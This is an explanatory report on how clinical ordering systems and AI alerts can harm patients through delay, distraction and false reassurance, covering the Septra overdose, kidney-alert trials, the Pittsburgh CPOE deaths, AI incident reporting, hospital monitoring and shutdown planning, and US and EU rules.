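Software can harm patients even when its output is correct, because it changes how long tasks take, what staff pay attention to and what they assume someone else has checked. It may delay treatment, and an alert may draw a nurse away from a sicker patient. Doctors and nurses may talk to each other less, or take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe. A single mistake may also pass through several automated steps without anyone stopping it. The best-documented cases involve ordering systems and simple rules rather than AI, but clinicians use AI tools through the same record systems and on the same wards.

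### Delay, distraction, lost conversation and silence

Delay is the easiest of these harms to see, because the record usually shows when staff ordered and gave each drug. In the warfarin hard-stop trial, four patients waited for a drug they needed. A step that adds a few minutes to every order makes little difference to most patients but could be fatal for a child in shock.

Harm from distraction is harder to trace because it falls on a patient who had no alert. Suppose a ward gets 20 false alerts in a night and nurses spend 15 minutes on each. Other patients lose five hours of nursing time, and if one of them bleeds unnoticed, nobody is likely to connect the bleeding with the alerts. A study that follows only flagged patients will miss this harm. Kaiser Permanente's evaluation included patients without alerts and found no rise in deaths, but the response nurses at its hospitals had no regular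 patients to leave.

Electronic orders can also replace conversations in which a nurse might have questioned the treatment. *The impact of electronic prescribing systems on healthcare professionals’ working practices*, a systematic review, describes a study in which doctors and nurses became less likely to discuss treatment with each other. This finding concerns working habits and doesn't show that patients were harmed. The danger is probably greatest with urgent orders, because a doctor may assume the nurse has seen the order when the nurse is at another bedside and hasn't looked at the screen. Miller (2005), describing Vanderbilt University's ordering system, considers it essential that staff still communicate life-critical orders in person.

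The absence of an alert is reassuring only if the software catches most dangers. *Finally some good news about CPOE*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports simulations at more than 200 hospitals in which ordering systems missed half of the routine problem orders and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Those results date from 2010, and current systems may do better.

Suppose software flags eight of 12 potentially fatal orders. A doctor who still checks the unflagged orders and catches half of the dangerous ones will miss two, while one who assumes that any order without an alert is safe will miss all four. The same problem affects risk scores such as the first Epic Sepsis Model, which missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

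### How one tablet became 38½

In July 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia went into the University of California, San Francisco's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and took Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. That evening he swallowed 38½ tablets instead of one. Just after midnight he complained of numbness and tingling all over his body, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He later had a major seizure but recovered.

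Robert Wachter, a doctor at the same university, reconstructed the error in *The Overdose* (2015). It began when a pharmacist asked the prescribing doctor to re-enter the order so that the dose would be 160 mg (The Doctor Weighs In, *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*). The order form accepted doses in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and it was set to the latter. The doctor typed 160, and the software multiplied it by the boy's weight.

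One tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient doctors use to measure the dose. At 160 mg per kilogram, the dose for the 38.5 kg boy came to 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets, one for each kilogram of his weight.

The software warned both the doctor and the pharmacist about the dose, and both closed the warning. The order then went to the pharmacy robot, which picks tablets from the shelves and seals them in barcoded packages. A pharmacist or technician filling the order by hand would probably have noticed how many tablets there were, but the robot packed them as ordered.

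GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) reports that the nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Levitt scanned the first tablet's barcode, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it depended on |
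|---|---|---|
| Weight-based unit setting | Doses that ignore a child's size | The doctor noticing the unit before typing |
| Dose warning to the doctor | An unusually high dose | The doctor reading a warning about a dose the pharmacist had just requested |
| Pharmacist's review | A wrong dose in the order | The doctor having entered the requested correction |
| Pharmacy robot | A mistake in picking or counting tablets | People having already checked the order |
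| Barcode scan | A tablet that did not match the order | The order being right |
| Nurse's judgement | A dose that looked strange | The scan not confirming a wrong dose |

The five safeguards made the process look safer than it was. If the doctor, pharmacist, robot, scan and nurse had each independently caught 90% of wrong doses, only one in 100,000 would have reached a patient. But the robot and the scan compared the tablets with the order, so neither could detect a mistake in the order itself. The three remaining checks would let through one such mistake in 1,000. If the nurse also relied on the scan, it would be one in 100, and more where doctors and pharmacists habitually close dose warnings. The scan may have done harm in this case, since Levitt might have telephoned the pharmacy about her doubt if it had not reassured her.

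Wachter uses the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of safety, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. In an extract published by Longreads, he argues that shrinking the holes or adding layers works better than trying to eliminate human error. A new layer helps only if it can catch errors the existing ones miss, which a second barcode scan would not have done because it would have confirmed the same 38½ tablets.

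The hospital could have left the unit box blank, which would have added a click but made doctors choose the unit every time. It could also have blocked any dose many times the maximum for the patient's weight. Doctors would almost never have a valid reason to order such a dose, so a hard stop would be much easier to justify here than for warfarin.

### Kidney alerts and deaths at two hospitals

In the overdose, investigators could trace the mistake from the order form to the patient. A randomised trial can detect harm that can't be seen in any individual case, but may leave the cause unknown. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function, which often causes no symptoms and which clinicians often fail to record. The alert used a simple rule based on creatinine, a waste product that builds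 up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

The trial enrolled 6,030 adults at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Software randomly assigned each patient to a visible or a silent alert. The visible alert popped up whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the chart. It linked to a menu of blood tests, urine tests and scans, but gave no patient-specific advice. The researchers did not need patients' consent, because the alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare.

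Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of patients without it (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians noticed the alert, since they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with it and 34.8% of those without it. The overall death rate was the same in both groups but differed between types of hospital.

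| Hospitals | Deaths with alert | Deaths without alert | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

Wilson and colleagues suggest three explanations. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or made them feel they had to act, perhaps for fear of legal trouble. Large teaching hospitals may also have other systems that protect patients from mistakes such as wrong doses. The researchers tested whether extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician alerted or the number of other alerts explained the deaths, and found that none did.

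The researchers consider chance unlikely. The P value for the difference in deaths was 0.003, so a difference this large would be rare if the alert had no effect. The death rate without the alert also matched the 8.6% that these hospitals had recorded two years before the trial, so an unusually healthy comparison group doesn't explain the result. The researchers had added a comparison between hospitals to their plan before alerts began at either non-teaching site.

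However, the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, so a rough correction would raise the P value from 0.003 to about 0.045. Adjusting for patients' initial condition reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58, so the patients with alerts were probably somewhat sicker to begin with.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. If the alert caused the whole difference, it killed about one in 14 patients it flagged at those two hospitals, although it changed clinicians' orders only slightly. Among patients with alerts, about 27 more died than expected at the non-teaching hospitals and about 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals. Taking the excess as proof of harm but not the shortfall as proof of benefit would need a justification. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating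 and say it is premature to blame the lack of teaching. Their advice against purely informational alerts for kidney injury doesn't depend on these deaths, since the alert had no overall benefit.

Later evidence gives some support to that advice. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts did not significantly change the risk of death (relative risk 0.96, 0.89 to 1.03). Kidney injury was less likely to worsen when alerts came with recommendations for care (0.85, 0.77 to 0.93). Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, which could mean harm, overtreatment or quicker treatment of patients who needed it. The researchers rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

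The Yale group also tested a more specific alert in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), which targeted patients taking drugs that can damage the kidneys. Clinicians stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*. A subgroup benefit calls for as much caution as a subgroup harm, but an alert about a drug at least gives the clinician something specific to do.

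### One ordering system at three children's hospitals

The strongest evidence for harm through delay comes from a Pittsburgh children's hospital that replaced handwritten orders with a computerised ordering system in 2002. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order*, studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). Afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), compared with about 15 if the earlier rate had continued. After adjustment, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high under the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

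The hospital had introduced the system everywhere within six days. Staff used to write orders while a child was on the way so that drugs were ready on arrival, but the new system accepted orders only once the child was in the hospital and registered. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, add that entering an order took minutes rather than seconds, which kept doctors away from patients. The hospital had also moved drugs from the bedside to a central pharmacy. According to MDedge, the hospital lacked working order sets, prepared groups of orders that a doctor can enter together for a common problem.

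Hospitals in Seattle and at Stanford then used ordering systems from the same supplier, Cerner, without a rise in deaths. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared the 13 months before and after the system was introduced in Seattle's children's intensive care unit. At Stanford's children's hospital, the adjusted death rate fell by 20%.

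| | Pittsburgh, 2002 | Seattle, 2003 | Stanford, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | All children in the hospital |
| Preparation | Six-day rollout, no working order sets | Lessons from Pittsburgh, standard order sets | Nearly two years of planning, extensive local changes |
| Urgent treatment | No orders before arrival, slower order entry | Order sets available from the start | Faster from order to drug, scan or test result |
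| Deaths | Rose from 2.8% to 6.6% | Did not rise | Fell by 20% |

Hospitals using the same supplier's software could therefore see more deaths, fewer deaths or no change. The speed of the switch doesn't explain the difference by itself, because Stanford also switched all at once. The hospitals differed much more in how they prepared, especially for patients who needed treatment within minutes.

Christopher Longhurst, who led the Stanford study, makes a similar argument in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013). Stanford found no significant change in harm from drugs, which was already rare, so fewer prescribing errors probably don't explain the fall in deaths. But urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results came faster. The time was saved between a doctor's decision and the start of the work, as the laboratory ran no faster. Longhurst suggests that this interval had lengthened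 in Pittsburgh. He also says the extra deaths there came in the first three months, which would fit a problem that staff later learned to work around.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. Each study compared a single hospital before and after the change. Friedman (2010), writing for Stanford, reports that other improvements in care may have contributed to the fall in deaths there, and the confidence interval for that fall runs from 0.8% to 40%. Seattle's study covered all children in intensive care, so harm confined to transferred children could have disappeared in the average. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, written by experts in ordering systems, calls the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies almost non-comparable. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* found no significant change in deaths among critically ill adults.

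Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, called for quality control over how hospitals introduce ordering systems, and the later results support this. They also show that he was too sweeping in calling the systems "not ready for prime time" in *Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*. Rehearsing the arrival of one critically ill child before launch could have revealed Pittsburgh's main problem.

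### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Harm from clinical AI is much less well documented in public than the Pittsburgh deaths or the San Francisco overdose. In August 2026, ECRI, a US non-profit patient-safety organisation, began collecting reports of AI errors and near misses through a network that has taken reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. According to ECRI, no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong output or how often that output reaches a patient. The network had begun to receive AI reports by November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

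ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

That last figure is not a count of injured patients, because an error can affect a decision without hurting anyone and two respondents may have described the same event. To record harm from AI, investigators need to establish both that a patient was hurt and that the software contributed, which can be difficult. For example, it is uncertain what part the unreliable alert display played in the death of the infant at Penda.

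A near miss is an error that could have hurt a patient but someone caught in time. For example, an officer at Penda who recognised and rejected unsafe advice in a red alert may have prevented harm. Near misses can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, but staff have less reason to report them because the patient wasn't harmed.

A predicted hazard may not have affected any patient yet. ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026 (Blum, 2026, *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard*). In an ECRI test that involved no patient, a chatbot approved placing an electrosurgical electrode over the shoulder blade, which could cause severe burns, according to HIT Consultant. ECRI chooses its annual hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and device tests, as it explains in *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats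 of 2026*. The top ranking therefore reflects expert judgement about danger, and does not mean that chatbots have injured more patients than any other technology.

Incident counts cannot give an error rate because they include neither the total number of errors nor how many times clinicians used the software. Suppose two hospitals each use an AI tool 10,000 times. The first has 20 errors and staff report half of them, so it files ten reports. The second has 100 errors and staff report 5% of them, so it files five. The second hospital looks twice as safe, although its error rate is five times as high.

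ECRI attributes the variation in reporting to complicated reporting systems and staff's fear of blame, according to TechTarget (2026). AI adds another difficulty, because a clinician has to recognise an error before reporting it. In the physician trials, many doctors accepted wrong advice, and doctors who believe the advice was right won't report it. In ECRI's survey, 35% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, which suggests that errors often go unrecognised. To measure its error rate, a hospital has to check a random sample of AI outputs, including those that nobody questioned.

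A single report can still justify a fix. The San Francisco hospital did not need to know how often doctors confuse milligrams with milligrams per kilogram before changing its order form.

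## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

A hospital can find some of these faults before software reaches a patient, and others only once staff depend on it. Every kind of test misses something, so a hospital needs several, starting with those that cannot hurt anyone. Researchers often stop after the early tests. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found that 76% had evaluated the software on past records. Thirty-two of the studies reported nothing about how the software fitted into clinical work or whether clinicians used it, and only four gave an override rate.

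### Tests before the full launch

The first step, which needs no software, is to watch how the ward handles patients who get worse, including at night, and find where the delays occur. If nurses usually notice the decline by 02:00 and the doctor arrives at 04:00, a better prediction will not help much. The New South Wales guideline that Awad and colleagues evaluated includes a form for setting out what a proposed alert is meant to achieve. One user also found it helpful to ask "why" five times with colleagues. On the ward with the 03:10 alert, they might start by asking why the patient reached intensive care late and end by asking why one doctor covers several wards, a staffing problem that an alert cannot change.

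The hospital controls what observers can see. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* describes a field study of 14 people in an intensive care unit for heart and chest surgery. The unit's leaders helped identify the interviewees, and privacy rules prevented audio recording on the unit. Staff picked by a manager may be reluctant to mention a workaround the manager dislikes. Observing current work also can't show how people will behave once the software is in use.

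In a simulation, staff use the software on invented patients. The simulation should include the normal workload. For example, a nurse on a simulated night shift might have six patients, a drug round and two telephone calls before the alert appears. Observers would record how long she takes to read it and whom she calls. They can also plant a wrong alert, which would be unethical with real patients, and check whether anyone notices the error. A quiet test with one user can miss serious faults. At Penda, the language model slowed down badly only when many clinicians used it at once.

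A simulation lasts a few hours and the participants know someone is watching, so it can't show whether nurses will still read the alert after six months. It also can't show how often the alert will be right, because the designers chose the patients.

A hospital can answer that second question with a silent trial because the trial uses live data. Old records can look more complete than they were at the time. If a nurse counts a patient's breathing rate at 02:50 and enters it at 03:30, the record may show only the earlier time. A test on past records would then give the model a figure at 03:10 that had not yet been entered. A silent trial exposes this fault, and also measures the number of alerts, the share that are correct and the patients the model misses. The hospital can compare the alert times with the staff rota to see how often two alerts would have needed the same response nurse at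 once.

The silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would have answered, misread or ignored the alerts, or whether a response would have helped the patients. To find out, the hospital has to switch the alert on, and a small pilot on one or two wards limits the damage if something is wrong. Pilots are useful for finding practical faults, such as pages sent to a doctor who has swapped shifts, or an acknowledgement that triggers another alert, as happened at Penda. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 18 studies and found smoother integration and more trust where frontline staff took part in design and deployment. Hospitals that involve their staff may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

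A pilot is much too small to show whether an alert reduces deaths. At Kaiser Permanente's rate of one new alert a day for every 35 patients, two wards with 60 patients between them would produce about 155 alerts in three months. If a fifth of flagged patients would normally die, that is 31 deaths, and a reduction as large as Kaiser's would mean five fewer. Chance alone could easily change the number by five. Staff on pilot wards also tend to be keen volunteers with the project team at hand, so results may be worse on later wards.

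### A rollout that allows comparison

Few hospitals can train every ward in the same week, so most have to stagger the launch. If they choose the order of wards at random, the rollout becomes a stepped-wedge trial, like SCREEN, and can detect benefits and harms that nobody could see in an individual patient.

A staggered rollout works only if the launches are far enough apart. With 12 wards, starting two a month leaves five months in which some wards have the alert and others do not. If all 12 start within three weeks, there is almost nothing to compare, which was a weakness of the RWJBarnabas evaluation. As in SCREEN, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the alert from the effects of anything else introduced with it.

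A validation result can also go out of date when the laboratory changes a test, the hospital opens a new surgical unit, or the supplier updates the model. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review of 22 studies, reports a fall in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.70 after deployment. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends repeating the validation after every material update.

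### Monitoring the 03:10 alert

Once the alert is live, the hospital needs measures that cover the software, the staff and the patients.

| Measure | What the hospital should count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per nurse shift | Every interruptive alert a nurse receives, from all tools | An average hides the night when one nurse gets most of them |
| Positive predictive value | Flagged patients who deteriorate within the model's time window | Successful treatment lowers it |
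| Lead time | Time from first alert to deterioration, with missed patients counted as zero | It looks longer if the analysis leaves out missed patients |
| Response time | Time from alert to bedside examination | Staff can acknowledge an alert without seeing the patient |
| Appropriate response | Expert judgements on a random sample of accepted, overridden and unanswered alerts | Reviewers who know the outcome may judge the decision by it |
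| Missed cases | Deaths, cardiac arrests and unexpected intensive care transfers with no earlier alert | Some deaths were expected, and no alert could have helped |
| Workload | Staff time per alert, and delays to other patients' care | Alert logs do not record the work that staff put off |
| Outcome | Deaths and cardiac arrests among all ward patients, flagged or not | They change for many reasons besides the alert |

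These measures reveal problems at very different speeds. If a hospital expects nine alerts a day and they arrive independently, a day with none should happen by chance about once in 20 years, so a silent day almost certainly means something has broken. A change in positive predictive value takes longer to detect. With 270 alerts in a month, a true value of 20% will usually produce a measured figure between 15% and 25%, so a real drop to 17% could go unnoticed for months. A change in deaths takes even longer to detect. Somebody should therefore check the number of alerts every day.

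*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while it gets worse at one hospital or for one group of patients. The hospital in the 03:10 case should therefore check the system's performance in surgical patients separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists incomplete logs and too little clinical detail among the other reasons monitoring systems fail. To investigate an incident, staff need to know which version of the software was running, what data it had, what it displayed and how the clinician interpreted it.

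There is little evidence on how best to test clinical AI before use or monitor it afterwards. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulation studies. The one guideline among them gave limited advice on measures and statistics. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists two basic questions for future research: which results should trigger action, and how to measure alert fatigue and over-reliance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that 47.4% of hospitals do not assess the accuracy of their AI.

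In November 2026, Yesil's *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* described a review of 12 studies, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers cannot check its selection criteria or its definition of formal oversight. Studies may also fail to report arrangements that the hospitals had, so the lack of reported oversight doesn't establish the title's claim that oversight ends. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a counterexample, a continuous system that combines controlled experiments, live clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking.

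### How treatment makes a true alert look false

Suppose the software flags 100 patients, and 30 of them would deteriorate if nobody intervened. In a silent trial, its positive predictive value is 30%. After launch, nurses go to the bedside and early treatment prevents 12 of the 30 deteriorations. Only 18 flagged patients now get worse, so the measured value falls to 18%. It would fall further if staff prevented more deteriorations, even though the model is as accurate as before.

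Doctors' responses to alerts can also raise the measured value. If the hospital counts an unexpected transfer to intensive care as deterioration, and doctors transfer seven of the other 70 patients as a precaution, the value rises from 18% to 25%. Those seven alerts count as correct only because doctors acted on them.

Retraining the model on these records could be dangerous. They would show many patients with fast breathing and falling blood pressure who recovered because they were treated early, and the model could learn that such patients are at low risk. It would then stop flagging similar patients, who would lose the benefit of early treatment.

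Once alerts change patients' care, no routine measure can fully separate the model's accuracy from the effects of that care. The hospital can keep the silent-trial result as a baseline, record the treatment that followed each alert and ask reviewers whether the patient needed it. During a staggered rollout, it can run the model silently on the waiting wards, where alerts don't affect care. Once every ward has the alert, withholding it from a random sample of patients would give the clearest answer, but that is hard to justify if the hospital believes the alert saves lives. As a partial substitute, the hospital can track how often patients who score just below the threshold deteriorate without an alert.

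### Eleven alerts at the Mayo Clinic

Monitoring a single tool will not show how it adds to everything else on the screen. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined alerts across the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. They define a malfunction as any undesired output in a particular workflow, so a rule that works exactly as written still malfunctions if it interrupts the wrong person.

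The method has three stages. The team first lists the hospital's alerts and chooses which to study. It then sorts them by number of overrides, plots the trends and shows the worst alerts to an existing panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff. If the panel can't explain an alert, the team interviews the people who built it and the people who receive it. Finally, the team decides which alerts to fix and how.

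From January to June 2023, the system generated 51 million alert events in hospital care, of which 3.7 million were interruptive. Of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of those 11 were stable over the six months. The analysis did not cover drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings.

| Alert | Times shown | Override rate | Panel's explanation |
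|---|---|---|---|
| Home medicines not verified | 303,166 | 99% | Doctors open the list before pharmacists have finished their part |
| Emergency department not on treatment team | 169,922 | 97% | It fires by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record |
| Suicidal thoughts | 141,431 | 98% | A listed diagnosis such as depression triggers it, whatever the reason for admission |
| Early screening for discharge | 120,552 | 86% | Compliance rules require the interruption |
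| Incomplete blood transfusion record | 117,186 | 96% | Staff cannot complete the record during that encounter |
| Allergies not verified | 101,397 | 98% | Doctors see it before the nurse or pharmacist has finished |
| Nutrition screening | 99,339 | 86% | Regulatory rule |
| Discharge planning | 54,364 | 86% | Regulatory rule |

Staff overrode these eight alerts about 1.05 million times. At five seconds each, the overrides would take eight hours of staff time every day. Two of the alerts interrupt doctors because a colleague has not finished a task, so the software could wait until the colleague is done. The panel attributed four of the eight to regulation or compliance, which makes them harder to remove, but a hospital could still ask whether the rule requires an interruption.

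The other three alerts rose sharply during the study. One warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the recorded infection. It surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to make up almost 10% of overrides. The technical team found no error in the logic and no recent change to the software, but the hospital had just ended universal masking for Covid-19. Infection-control staff had wanted the alert as a list for their own use, but a later version interrupted bedside nurses, who did not think responding to it was their job. Many of those nurses were new. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff only.

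No test of the software alone would have found this fault. But Al Wahsh and colleagues give no override figures from after the redesign, so the study shows that the method can find and explain a bad alert but doesn't show that it reduces fatigue. The explanations in the table are also the panel's opinions rather than the results of chart reviews. Ranking alerts by overrides cannot find an alert that has never fired when it should, which may be more dangerous than one that fires too often.

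Al Wahsh and colleagues conclude that every alert needs someone in clinical practice who stays responsible for it. At Mayo, the people who proposed an alert had to report on it soon after launch, but it was unclear who was responsible for it after that.

### Switching off a whole tool

Clear responsibility for an AI tool matters most when the tool has to be stopped. Bruce (2026), in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that hospital technology leaders now plan how to turn a tool off before they launch it. Someone also needs the authority to do so. In a radiology example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives this authority to a group that includes senior radiologists and safety staff, who can restrict or suspend the AI and require updates or retraining. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, argues that hospitals, suppliers and regulators often leave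 such responsibilities unclear, and proposes assigning them for every stage of a tool's life.

The senior nurse or doctor on duty should be able to suspend a deterioration alert immediately if it fails at night, because a committee that meets monthly cannot respond in time. Restarting the alert should require the committee's agreement. Making it easier to stop than to restart is sensible if a few hours without the tool do less harm than a few hours of wrong output. The hospital should also review needless suspensions, because turning off a tool that saves lives harms patients too.

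The hospital does not always need to withdraw the tool completely. It could turn the tool off on the affected wards, return to an earlier version, or hide the output from clinicians while the software keeps running for engineers to examine.

A points score such as NEWS2 is the obvious replacement for an AI deterioration score. The hospital has to choose its threshold in advance, because at the moderate threshold in the Yale comparison, NEWS2 flagged far more patients than one response nurse could visit. The nurse should continue her rounds in any case, since much of the benefit may come from her.

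The main danger after a shutdown is that staff assume patients are stable because there are no alerts. The record should therefore replace the score with a notice, such as "risk score off since 03:40, use NEWS2", and staff should mention it at handover. If the data feed failed at 22:00 and nobody noticed until 03:40, someone also has to find and check on the patients who had no valid score in between. An occasional practice shift without the software would show whether nurses still know how to calculate NEWS2 and whom to call.

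### American rules on what clinicians can see

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US regulator of drugs and medical devices issued on 29 January 2026, explains which decision support escapes regulation as a medical device. The software must pass four tests:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single blood pressure reading or a clinical guideline.
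3. It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth test most directly affects what the screen shows. According to National Law Review's summary, the supplier must clearly state the intended use and users, describe the input data, and explain the methods, validation and limitations in plain language. The output must also include enough patient context for the clinician to judge it.

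A warning about penicillin for an allergic patient could pass all four tests, but the 03:10 alert probably could not. The alert might pass the first test, because routine vital signs taken one at a time generally do not count as a pattern. However, the FDA's examples of software it still regulates as a device include software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, and a score that predicts deterioration 12 hours ahead is very similar. Software that gives one specific answer fails the third test, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. The experiments on advice formats give little reason to object to this exception, since lists of options did no better than a single recommendation.

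Software that fails a test is not prohibited, but the device rules apply to it. The guidance is not binding. The fourth test covers whether a clinician can review the reasons, not whether a nurse with six patients will review them or spot a mistake if she does. FDA clearance also does not show that patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that researchers had evaluated only three of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025 on outcomes such as death or readmission.

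A second set of US rules covers suppliers of health record software. Since January 2025, certified record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

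The government has decided to drop these duties. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5 from the federal office that oversees health-record standards, was due for publication on 28 October 2026. It takes effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December, though some provisions start on 1 January 2027. In early December 2026 the old requirements are still formally in force, but only for a few more weeks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the saving from the whole rule at $1.55 billion.

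The change may make little difference at the bedside, because few nurses would have read 31 facts about a risk score during a shift. It matters more to the people who choose the software. A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract, but small hospitals have less bargaining power than large ones. A hospital that can't get these facts will depend even more on its own silent trial.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

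The EU AI Act (2024) sets more direct requirements for the human interface of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override the output, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations using the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

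These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The rules for uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency patient triage, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, and most deterioration scores would probably fall into this group.

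A hospital that wants to comply with Article 14 could start with the 03:10 alert. The nurse would need to know that the score is less reliable soon after surgery, be able to reject it without filling in a long form, and know who can turn it off. The Act does not set a maximum number of alerts per nurse, so the hospital would have to check that she has time to do any of this.
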